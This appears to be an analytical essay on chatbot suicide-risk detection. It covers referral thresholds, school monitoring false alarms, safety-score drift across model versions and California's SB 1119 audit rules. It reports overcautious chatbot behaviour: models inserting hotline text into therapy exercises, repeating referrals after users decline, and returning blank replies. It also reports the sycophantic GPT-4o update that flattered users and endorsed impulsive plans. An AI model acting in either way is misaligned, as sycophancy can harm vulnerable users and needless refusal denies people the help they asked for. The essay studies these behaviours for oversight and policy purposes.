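The lawsuits against OpenAI concern people whom a chatbot allegedly failed to protect. False alarms can also do harm, and how much depends on how the operator responds. A needless hotline banner may briefly irritate the user, while a needless call to a parent may reveal something the user had told nobody else. An operator therefore has to decide how sure it must be before each kind of response.

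### How the costs of errors set the threshold

Suppose a detector estimates that a conversation has probability p of being a true case. If the operator acts, the expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of acting needlessly. If it does nothing, the expected cost of a miss is p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when the second cost is larger, which gives a simple rule:

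act when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless hotline banner, the threshold for showing the banner is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If a miss is 4 times as bad as a needless call to a parent, the threshold for calling is 1/5, or 20%. These ratios are invented, and clinicians or legislators might choose very different ones, but no single threshold can suit both actions.

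C_miss is the harm that the action would have prevented, so it depends on how well the action works. Suppose a call to a helpline prevents 20,000 times as much harm as a needless banner causes. If 1 in 100 people in crisis who see the banner make the call, a miss is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1 in 1,000 do, the ratio is 20 and the threshold rises to about 4.8%.

In the earlier example of 1,000,000 monthly conversations, 8.7% of the 10,940 flagged conversations were true cases. That is far above 0.5%, so showing a banner in all of them is justified, but too low to justify calling every parent. Asking the flagged users the four ASQ questions raised the share of true cases to about 43%. But if only one true case in ten involves immediate danger, about 4% of the remaining users are in immediate danger, so the operator still needs a better assessment before it calls anyone's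 parents.

These are averages for whole groups, but the rule applies to each conversation, so it works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the conversations it scores at 20% are true cases. Calibration is hard to check at low probabilities. If clinicians read 1,000 conversations scored at 0.5% and found the expected five true cases, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

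An operator also has to show compliance separately at each threshold. A detector might catch 95% of suicidal expressions at the threshold for showing a banner but only 60% of immediate dangers at the threshold for calling a parent. The cases that should not trigger a response also differ by threshold. For the parent call, they include people who have suicidal thoughts but are in no immediate danger, and a test on harmless conversations does not measure how often the operator would call those people's parents.

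Stamatis and colleagues set a low threshold for flagging conversations and accepted some false alarms because a flag only sent the conversation to a clinician. Their judge model flagged 11 of the 600 randomly chosen conversations, and 5 of the 11 were false alarms.

Better detectors can also reduce false alarms without adding misses. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a method that makes more model calls when a text is ambiguous. On one dataset, it produced 40% fewer false alarms than a single call, while the miss rate stayed at 28% to 29%. The paper attributes the lack of improvement in the miss rate to poor labels.

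### School monitoring software

Most of the field evidence on false alarms comes from US schools, many of which use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. According to *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, nine in ten secondary teachers in one survey said their schools monitored students online. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that the companies that sell this software keep their false-alert rates private, so the public can learn them only where a school keeps its own records.

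According to records kept in Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's software alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

The officials therefore judged about a third of the alerts useful. That figure can't be applied directly to a chatbot, because Gaggle also looks for violence and nudity and the officials were not necessarily clinicians. It also doesn't account for students the software missed. The alerts took up staff time too. After the district introduced the software in 2023, its leaders said that insufficient training had left staff unprepared and overwhelmed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system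 that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, within a year. That was about 10% of the district's enrolment, and the share at its arts school was about one in four. A high alert rate doesn't prove that most alerts are false. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, cite survey results in which about 20% of US high school students had seriously considered suicide. But many of the students Gaggle flagged may not have been at risk. One arts student had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

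Responses to the alerts varied widely. A counsellor in Vancouver welcomed even false alarms because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on mental health examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Lurye quotes a lawyer who says that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. The figures don't show how many of the students were in danger, so some hospitalisations may have saved lives and others may have been needless.

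In the most extreme case in Lurye's report, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that Gaggle had flagged in a chat with classmates, and she spent the night in jail. Tennessee requires schools to report every threat of mass violence immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended, to intervene before a problem reached the police. The software's error rate alone would not have revealed this harm, because the same alert could have led to a talk with a teacher.

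Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one school board member defended it as a trade "for the greater good". Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many of those students would otherwise have come to harm, which a count of alerts can't show.

### Alerts to parents

Burke and colleagues surveyed 217 parents who had recently received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's messages, searches and social media. For 32% of them, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk. This strongly supports notifying parents, since many young people never tell them. About three-quarters of the parents responded by asking the child directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third locked up or looked for dangerous items at home.

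Of the parents, 62% said the alert had a positive effect on their overall relationship with their child, and 35% said it had no effect. But about a quarter said it had harmed the child's trust in them, and nearly a third limited the child's use of a phone or other device. A teenager could easily see such a limit as punishment and disclose less next time.

The study provides little evidence about false alarms because it excluded parents who felt no concern after reading the alert. Of the 290 people who completed most of the survey, 73 (25%) were excluded for this reason, and an earlier screening question had removed others. MMGuardian deliberately makes its alerts very sensitive, so they can pick up slang or messages about someone else. Nobody has independently validated the alerts. The parents had also chosen to pay for monitoring, and the researchers did not ask the children, who might have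 described the effect on trust differently.

### How users react to referrals and refusals

In Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues' *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), 53 adults described turning to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None of them reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. Some felt dismissed, and another was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", then went to sleep without calling.

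This is weak evidence that referrals fail. The participants were volunteers recruited through a mental health charity, more than half had never tried a helpline, and only four described active suicidal thoughts. Even if all 53 had been a random sample of people who received a referral, finding that none called would be compatible with about 5% of such people calling. A much smaller percentage would still matter at ChatGPT's scale. If 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week called a helpline, helplines would receive 12,000 more calls a week.

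Many participants got help in other ways. After the conversation, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot suggested. The survey had no comparison group, so some might have done the same without a chatbot. Ajmani and colleagues argue that chatbots should prepare people to seek help, for example by helping them work out whom to contact and what to say, and should keep the helpline as one option among several.

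Interviews help explain why a referral can go wrong. A clinician in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) said that a bare crisis number could make a person feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". A user in the same study distrusted the 988 line because it had checked their location during an earlier contact. Recommending 988 again would probably not help that user, but a different service might.

A chatbot could discover such objections by asking, but chatbots rarely do. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots asked what was stopping the user in only 2.0% of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help after a refusal. Chatbots from GLM and Kimi asked most often, in about one in ten replies.

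*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself harm a distressed user, who may experience a scripted disclaimer as rejection just after confiding in the chatbot. The paper proposes a concept and does not measure how often this happens. Its argument applies mainly to chatbots that end the conversation, so a study that grouped those refusals with referrals that let the user keep talking could make referrals look more harmful than they are.

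None of this research randomly assigned distressed users to receive different responses. Researchers could run such an experiment to compare a banner alone, a banner with a continuing conversation, and a question about barriers to getting help, then count how many people in each group contacted a helpline or another person. The experiment would need safeguards, but every group could receive at least the referral that the law requires.

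### Needless crisis responses in current models

Most evidence on how often chatbots overreact comes from unusual settings. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on therapy exercises in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. In 250 scenarios the model had to support prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. A model that interrupts to calm the patient or recommend a hotline can defeat the purpose of the exercise.

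The researchers flagged 274 cases in which a model inserted hotline text where it was clinically inappropriate. A Gemini model accounted for 139, Qwen for 83, GPT-OSS-20B for 50 and Claude Sonnet for 2. Differences this large suggest that a model can avoid most of these insertions. In separate exercises on challenging negative thoughts, one model's task completion fell from 92% to 71% when the scenarios were more severe.

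However, these exercises simulate supervised treatment, and an ordinary chatbot usually can't tell whether a therapist is involved. Outside therapy, a hotline number may be the right response to a user who describes a traumatic memory and mentions self-harm. The 274 cases therefore don't show how often chatbots bother people who don't need help.

Nepal and colleagues' study can't show this either, because every conversation began with a suicidal statement. The severity of that statement made little difference to the chatbot's first response but more difference later. After the user had refused help and changed the subject to medieval history, the chatbot brought up the referral again in 40% of the conversations that began with a passive wish to be dead and in 68% of those that began with an intention to act.

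Some overcautious systems return blank replies, as the filter in Rein and colleagues' test did. The researchers point out that a benchmark that rewards refusal would count every blank as a pass. If the user had expressed no suicidal thoughts, a blank reply is both a false alarm and an especially bad response.

To measure needless referrals properly, an evaluator would need a large set of harmless conversations, including difficult ones such as song lyrics, crime fiction, history essays and questions from worried relatives. Showing that a chatbot makes needless referrals in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them would take 2,995 independent conversations with no such referral. The evaluator should report results for ordinary and difficult conversations separately.

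### Tiered responses under SB 1119

California's SB 1119, which the governor approved on September 10, 2026, requires different responses to different levels of risk. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law keeps the existing duty to refer any user who expresses suicidal thoughts and adds duties towards users under 18 from July 1, 2027.

| Who is covered | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
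| Any user | The user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" | A crisis referral |
| Users under 18 | The operator's crisis response protocol applies | Timely support with a clear crisis referral |
| Users under 18 | The operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm | A notice to a parent whose account is linked, or direct access to a crisis helpline, or both |

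The act doesn't define "credible" or "imminent", so operators have to choose the threshold for the last row. The duty also begins only when the operator "determines" that a threat exists. An operator whose detector underestimates severe risks would rarely make that determination, and could then claim that the duty never arose. An auditor would have to test how the operator makes that determination, using conversations that clinicians have rated for severity.

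An operator can meet this duty by letting the child connect directly to a helpline, without notifying a parent. A needless helpline button does far less harm than a needless notice, so under the decision rule the button should have a much lower threshold. An operator could sensibly show the button to every child it refers and reserve notices for the clearest cases. An operator that never sent notices would avoid false alarms to parents but would leave some parents unaware of a real danger.

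The act makes an exception to parental notice where the notice would risk a threat of serious harm to the child. A child who writes that a parent is violent may be in more danger after a notice. If so, the notice prevents no harm, and under the decision rule it is unjustified however probable a crisis is. The operator also needs a way to recognise these cases, and a test of parental notices should include them.

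The act also requires operators to tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may be notified, and to tell them when this happens. Burke and colleagues suggest that alerts may damage trust more when a child did not know the extent of the monitoring. Advance warning could therefore protect trust, though it could also lead some children to say nothing. A false alarm can also leave a lasting record, because once an operator has notified a parent, it must keep for at least three years any conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm.

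*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that already responds to risk in tiers. When its detector finds a possible risk, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the conversation within 24 hours. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks how severe it is, recommends a hotline and helps the student write a safety plan, while the system alerts school staff. This avoids many needless alerts, and a clinician still checks the students' denials. But a student in immediate danger who says no may wait up to a day for a person to notice.

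### Whether penalties for misses encourage overcaution

One argument against penalising only misses follows from the decision rule. An operator will apply the rule to its own losses, which differ from those of its users. Under SB 1119, a negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 per affected child, while a needless referral carries no penalty. If the operator loses nothing from needless referrals, its threshold falls to zero, and its safest policy is to add a hotline number to every conversation or refuse to discuss distress. People who turned to a chatbot because they feared judgment might then stop talking about their problems anywhere.

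The opposing argument is that a needless referral does little harm compared with missing a crisis, which may be fatal. Most people can ignore a hotline number, and operators already have a commercial reason not to annoy their users. On this view, a law that penalised false alarms would make operators hesitate in the ambiguous cases where a referral might help.

The studies support the second argument when the response is a banner, and the first when it is more drastic. Some people find repeated referrals frustrating, but none of these studies shows that an unnecessary hotline number caused serious harm. The harm in the school cases came from arrests and possibly from involuntary hospitalisation. A referral also doesn't have to end the conversation. In Nepal and colleagues' test, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies after the user refused help. The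 other three (two Gemini models and Grok 4.7) repeated the referral most persistently and offered to continue much less often.

The models in these results already operate under laws about missed detections, at least in California and New York, and they don't usually respond to suicidal statements with blanket refusal. The test did not include milder conversations, so the results don't rule out overcaution there. None of this research has measured how many people stop confiding in a chatbot after a needless warning, or what happens to them, so the central empirical claim of the first argument remains untested.

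SB 1119 has no separate penalty for false alarms, but it may cover the worst ones indirectly. Operators must assess and reduce the risk of certain harms to children, including "a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights". A child who suffered actual harm because an operator ignored the exception for dangerous notices could also try to sue. Colorado's August draft would not penalise needless referrals, but its referral accuracy figure would reveal them. FPF warned Colorado's Attorney General that operators may be unsure of the consequences of acting on sensitive statements unless the drafting is clearer, and asked for a definition of the "repeated or severe crisis indicators" that require escalation.

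A group of current and former students in Lawrence has filed a federal lawsuit challenging the school district's monitoring itself. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* reports that the suit accuses the district of "drag-net searches and seizures" of students' expression without any suspicion of wrongdoing. A victory could limit how public schools scan for signs of self-harm. It would affect chatbot companies much less, because constitutional limits on searches bind public bodies and generally not private businesses.

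## Repeated tests across model versions

A measured detection rate describes one version of a chatbot at one time. Operators replace the underlying model every few months and adjust the software around it more often, so a test from January may not accurately describe the product people use in June.

### How much scores change between versions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares four successive ChatGPT models on the same two self-harm tests. One test uses fixed, difficult conversations modelled on real traffic. The other has a simulated user try to draw out unsafe replies. Each score is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's content policy.

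| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 88.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 87.8% | 91.3% |

OpenAI released all four models within about six months. GPT-5.2 Instant was much safer than its predecessor on both tests, but the next two models lost part of the gain. In the test with simulated users, the share of unsafe replies rose from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 8.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The models that reason for longer before answering also improved and then declined. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives fixed-conversation scores of 92.6%, 96.1% and 98.7% for three successive versions, then 95.9% for GPT-5.5.

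These scores show that behaviour in crisis conversations can get worse as well as better between model versions, but not that ChatGPT missed more suicidal users. The scores don't measure detection, since a reply can follow the policy and still omit a crisis line, and OpenAI tested the models without the product's other safeguards.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant on self-harm because the difference between them is not statistically significant. But GPT-5.5 Instant scores 5.8 points lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on the fixed conversations and 6.3 points lower with simulated users. The card does not give the number of conversations, but the 5.8-point drop would be statistically significant if the fixed set had more than about 200.

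Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. A detector that lost one percentage point in each of five updates would fall from 95% to 90% without any single update looking serious. An operator should also compare each new version with a fixed baseline, such as the last version whose results it gave to a regulator.

The table can't include earlier results because OpenAI changed how it reports the test. In October 2025, OpenAI gave separate scores for conversations about self-harm intent and requests for self-harm instructions. Between the August 15 and October 3 versions, the score for intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, and the score for instructions rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. A third score, for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

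Gains like the last one are probably larger than the real improvement, because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail 10% of all cases, independently of each other. On a test made only of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 90%.

The next release, in November 2025, reversed some of the progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on the mental health test, and that GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor on self-harm prompts that included images. OpenAI released both models and said it was working on the image problem. Finding a decline before release protects users only if the operator has decided in advance how large a decline would stop the release.

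Newer models may have improved again. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use, though that claim covers many kinds of request.

Few independent tests compare successive versions of a model. In the DistressBench comparison of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, even whether the score rose or fell depended on how the testers counted blank replies.

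### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company's review, the update had done well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

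A model that became more sycophantic between versions could still pass a test for crisis referrals by giving the right hotline number, then agree with a user's reasons for wanting to die. Adding more cases of the same kind would not expose the problem, because the test does not measure sycophancy.

### What can change detection

The most obvious cause of drift, a change in detection performance over time, is new model weights. The K-Bench scores showed that changing the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can matter as much. An operator can change detection performance by editing a single number, a classifier's cut-off. Routing some conversations to a different model can also cause drift. In 2025, OpenAI began redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models.

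Memory features let earlier conversations influence later replies, so a chatbot that passes every test with a new account may behave differently after months of use. California's SB 1119, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, addresses this by barring operators from turning on memory by default for children aged 16 and over unless they have effective guardrails against "the risk of degradation" of their safety measures.

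Detection can also get worse when the operator changes nothing. Young people adopted "unalive" as a substitute for "kill" partly to avoid moderation software, and a classifier trained before the word spread might not recognise it. Referrals can become outdated too. In July 2025 the US government closed the "press 3" option on the 988 crisis line, which connected LGBTQ young people to specialised counsellors. A model trained on older text could correctly detect that a user is at risk but still recommend that option.

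### Testing for a decline

Suppose an operator wants to know whether an update has reduced sensitivity from 95% to 90%. If it tests each version on a separate sample, the number of true cases needed per version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size (80% power). The formula gives about 430 true cases per version. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take more than 8,000 per version.

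Running the same cases on both versions usually requires fewer. Suppose 200 true cases give these results:

| | New version detects | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 178 | 12 | 190 |
| Old version misses | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 90%. McNemar's test, which OpenAI uses in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, is based only on the 14 cases where the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time. If the same two scores came from separate samples of 200, the probability would be about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold.

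Testing both versions on the same cases requires fewer cases when the versions make similar errors. If only the old version is correct on 6% of the cases and only the new version is correct on 1%, about 220 cases give 80% power to detect the difference. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the test needs about 440 cases, almost as many per version as testing each on separate cases. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, the operator should also run the old version twice to estimate how much of the difference between versions is noise.

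A statistically clear fall in a score still needs investigation, because the test may count permitted responses as failures. GPT-5.5's score on hateful content dropped from 94.3% to 86.8%, but OpenAI examined the failures and found that they came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

Missing a real decline in sensitivity is the more dangerous mistake for crisis detection. A result that is not statistically significant does not show that sensitivity stayed the same, and an operator that tests only 30 cases will rarely find a significant decline. A rule that blocked updates only after a significant decline would therefore give operators a reason to run small tests.

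A regulator could instead require a non-inferiority test, in which the operator has to show that the new version is worse by no more than a stated margin. This puts the burden of proof on the operator but sometimes delays a harmless update. If both versions detect 95% of true cases and the margin is two percentage points, testing them on separate samples would require about 1,860 true cases per version for 80% power. Testing both on the same cases would require about 790 if the versions disagreed on 4% of them.

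### Fixed and rotating test sets

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that an operator runs on every version. It allows the paired comparison above, and a new failure on an old case is easy to investigate. But developers repair the failures they see, so scores rise faster on those cases than on others. OpenAI replaced its standard tests as its main measure because its models had come close to the maximum score. A fixed set also lacks slang that appeared after it was written.

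A hidden rotating set addresses both problems. People outside the development team write new cases each quarter and retire old ones, so developers cannot train on the test cases. But if this quarter's cases are harder than last quarter's, the new version will seem less sensitive than the old one even if it is not. The operator can check by running the old version on the new cases, if it still has access to that version. A company that licenses its model may lose access when the supplier withdraws the old version.

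Recent conversations can serve the same purpose. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations typical of recent traffic, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. This tests the model on the words people currently use. However, the earlier replies came from the old model, so the method cannot show how a conversation would have developed with the new one.

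OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite replies in its own past conversations. The rewritten replies were unsafe at different rates from replies in actual use, which showed that the method itself introduced bias. OpenAI calls the method experimental, though its earlier research found that the method could predict whether a new model would cause a very large increase in unsafe replies.

### Staged release and live alarm rates

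In a staged release, the operator gives an update to a small share of users and watches for problems before extending it. This limits how many people a bad update can harm, but it is a weak test of crisis detection. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 monthly conversations, a release to 1% of traffic would cover about 10 true cases a month. Reaching 430 cases would take 43% of the traffic, and clinicians would still have to find the cases the detector missed. OpenAI acknowledges that its live trials of GPT-5.1 had wide error bars for this reason. For self-harm, the trials showed no change for one model and an improvement for the other, both with low statistical confidence.

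After full release, an operator can plot the detector's monthly alarm count on a control chart, a graph with limits that mark the normal range of variation. This takes little extra work because operators already count alarms. In the example, the detector raises 10,940 alarms a month, and the limits are about 10,630 and 11,250. Chance alone would rarely move the count outside them. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, the count would drop by only 50. Sensitivity would have to fall below about 64% to push the expected count below the lower limit, but a rise of little more than 3% in false alarms would push it above the upper limit, so the chart mostly monitors false alarms.

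Real traffic also varies with news, school terms and the number of users, which would widen the limits further. A chart that adds up small deviations over time is more sensitive, but if it were set to give one false signal every 30 years, it would typically need more than two years of monthly counts to detect the fall to 90%. An update that lost 300 true cases and added 300 false alarms would not change the count.

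A chart of known cases works much better. Suppose the operator uses test accounts to send 100 messages a day through the live product, drawn from a large pool of true cases. At 95% sensitivity, the product misses about 5 a day. If the operator investigates whenever it misses 12 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation on about one day in 230. If sensitivity fell to 90%, there would be about a 90% chance of triggering an investigation within a week.

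This would quickly reveal a broken classifier or a cut-off that someone had moved by mistake. It would not reveal failures that occur only in long conversations, with words outside the pool, or when the chatbot does not detect that it is being tested. The operator would also have to exclude the test accounts from its statutory reports, since 100 a day would otherwise add up to 36,500 referrals a year.

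### "Substantial modification" under SB 1119

From July 1, 2027, SB 1119 requires operators that admit children to complete a risk assessment before they release a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot. The act defines a substantial modification as "a new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes" the chatbot's "functionality or performance". The assessment must summarise the results of evaluations for each covered harm and explain the methods. An operator that used only public benchmarks has to justify not running other tests. If the assessment shows a greater risk to children, the operator also needs an independent audit before release.

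The act does not define "materially" or make clear whether the condition applies to every new version or only to an "other update". If it applies only to an "other update", any new version would require an assessment, however small the change. Three invented updates to a chatbot with 95% sensitivity show how the definition might work.

If an operator replaces its language model with the next generation, the change almost certainly meets the definition, even if sensitivity for crisis detection stays at 95%. The definition is not limited to safety, and a new model will change the chatbot's functionality or performance in many other ways. The operator therefore has to do the assessment.

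Another operator raises its classifier's cut-off to reduce needless banners, and sensitivity falls to 85%. The chatbot's responses are unchanged, so the operator may regard this as routine maintenance. It could also argue that the classifier is separate from the chatbot. The better reading is that the change counts, because users receive fewer referrals and the product's performance has changed materially. But the operator would know this only if it had tested the new cut-off, so in practice it has to measure performance before it can decide whether the law requires an assessment.

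In the last example, a supplier updates the model that an operator licenses, without changing its name, and sensitivity falls to 88%. The definition does not specify who must make the update, so this probably counts too. But the operator cannot assess a change before release if it learns of the change afterwards. It would need a contract that guarantees advance notice, or a dated version of the model that the supplier agrees not to alter. The problem is real, since OpenAI warns in its system cards that scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch.

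A drop in performance caused by new slang or a closed hotline would not count, because the model was not updated. A series of small updates might also fall outside the definition if the operator compared each version only with the one before it.

Under Colorado's August draft, by contrast, the Colorado Department of Law would consider whether safeguards "remained effective following model updates" as one factor in judging whether a service encourages emotional dependence. The draft uses similar factors to judge an operator's measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence for minors. It sets no such test for crisis detection, which it leaves to the reliability checks that operators describe in their annual reports. Because those checks have to continue over time, they would also cover slang and outdated hotlines, which SB 1119's definition leaves out. However, an annual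 report could reach the state many months after a harmful update.

### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Under FDA guidance for AI software finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and each update passes the agreed tests.

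A similar plan for a chatbot could allow new versions of the same model, cut-offs within a stated range and corrections to hotline details. Before each model or cut-off change, the operator would test both versions on 790 true cases and show that sensitivity had fallen by no more than two points from the approved baseline. The new version would also have to stay below a limit on false alarms, and the operator would have to keep the old version ready in case the new one failed in use. Adding voice or long-term memory would fall outside the plan and require a full assessment.

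This would remove most of the uncertainty about what is "material", because the operator and the regulator would have agreed on it in advance. It would also stop an operator from choosing an easier test after seeing the results. But none of the five state laws compared earlier has an agency approve chatbots before release, and SB 1119 leaves the operator to decide whether its own update is substantial. A state that wanted such plans would need staff who could judge them.

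The method also suits medical devices better than general chatbots. A device that looks for one disease has a narrow purpose, so its manufacturer can describe the likely changes and test for their main effects. A new language model can change almost everything a chatbot does. The GPT-4o update might well have passed under a plan written in early 2025, since OpenAI's release checks did not include sycophancy. A chatbot plan would also need to let expert testers stop a release for reasons not listed in advance.

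## Audits, certification and who vouches for the result

An operator's own test results are hard to trust unless someone outside the company checks them. How much an outside check proves depends on who does it, who pays for it, what it covers and who sees the findings. California has three arrangements that differ on these points, and the oldest involves no outside check.

| Arrangement | Who examines | Who pays | What they examine | Who sees the result |
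|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 annual report | The operator | The operator | Its own referral count and protocol | The state, which posts the data online |
| SB 1119 child safety audit | An outside auditor the operator chooses | The operator | Policies, internal controls and records of testing | The operator gets the full report, while the Attorney General and the public get summaries |
| SB 813 verification (voluntary) | An organisation the state has designated | Usually the company under assessment | AI risks, using metrics the verifier proposes | The law doesn't require publication |

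SB 243 would originally have required third-party audits. Amendments of September 4, 2025 replaced them with self-reporting, according to Bennett's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the state Assembly. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, then withdrew its support, partly over the lost audits, and warned that the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". TechNet, a technology trade association, later defended the change, arguing that the audits would have been a substantial burden and could have exposed proprietary information, according to Tosney's 2026 analysis of SB 1119 for the Assembly's privacy committee.

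Under the law as enacted, the operator counts its own referrals and describes its own protocol. If it reported 10,000 referrals when the true number was 1,000, the Office of Suicide Prevention would have no independent figure to compare with the report.

### What an SB 1119 auditor examines

SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, brings audits back, but only for operators that let children use their chatbots. An operator that identifies minors and keeps them out has to comply only with the rules on determining users' ages (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

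The other operators must have a first audit by January 1, 2029, or before launching a chatbot if that is later. They need another every two years and before any substantial modification that their own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

According to the text GovBuddy reproduces, the auditor reports whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the act. The report must describe the operator's internal controls and its measures against harm, "including documentation of the testing that was performed" to see whether those measures work. The auditor must therefore report on the operator's tests but need not run any. The act sets no detection rate, so the auditor has no figure to compare the results with.

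Suppose an operator tests its detector on 50 plainly worded messages, catches all of them and files the result. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the operator has a crisis protocol, follows it and has tested it, but would still know almost nothing about how well the detector performs. A detector that catches all 50 could still miss almost 6% of plainly worded messages, and the test doesn't measure how well it catches hints or slang.

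The act grants auditors access to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could include test conversations, clinicians' labels for them and a history of changes to the detector's cut-off. It doesn't mention access to users' conversations, so an auditor who wanted to sample unflagged ones would probably need the operator's agreement. The operator can also restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These limits protect users and trade secrets, but they make it harder for an auditor to recalculate a published figure.

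The audit covers only the duties in SB 1119. The older duty to maintain a protocol for users of all ages is in a different chapter of the code and has no audit requirement. Many operators probably use the same detector for adults and children, in which case an audit for one group would reveal something about the other. An operator that admits only adults will have no audit of its detector.

The revenue exemption covers many of the products that most need checking. In tests by Liao and colleagues, companion apps made far fewer crisis referrals than general assistants. Companion app makers are probably much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and an app can have millions of users but little revenue.

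The two-year interval is long compared with the pace of updates. OpenAI released four default ChatGPT models in about six months, and at that rate about sixteen could appear between audits. The rule on riskier modifications is meant to cover this gap, but whether it applies depends on the operator's own assessment. An operator that tests its updates poorly is less likely to find an increase in risk, and so less likely to trigger an early audit.

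Illinois has taken a similar approach to catastrophic AI risks. From January 1, 2028, large developers of the most advanced AI models must hire an outside auditor every year, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor reports on compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage those risks, and does not assess crisis detection.

### Which version of the audit rules applies

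SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. If it does not, the version that applies requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and bars the operator from making payment depend on the results. If AB 1405 does take effect by then, the version that applies contains neither rule.

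Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. California bills normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, and the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) doesn't suggest an exception, so the second version will almost certainly apply. The official digest printed with SB 1119 still mentions the perjury signature, so summaries based on it may describe a rule that never takes effect.

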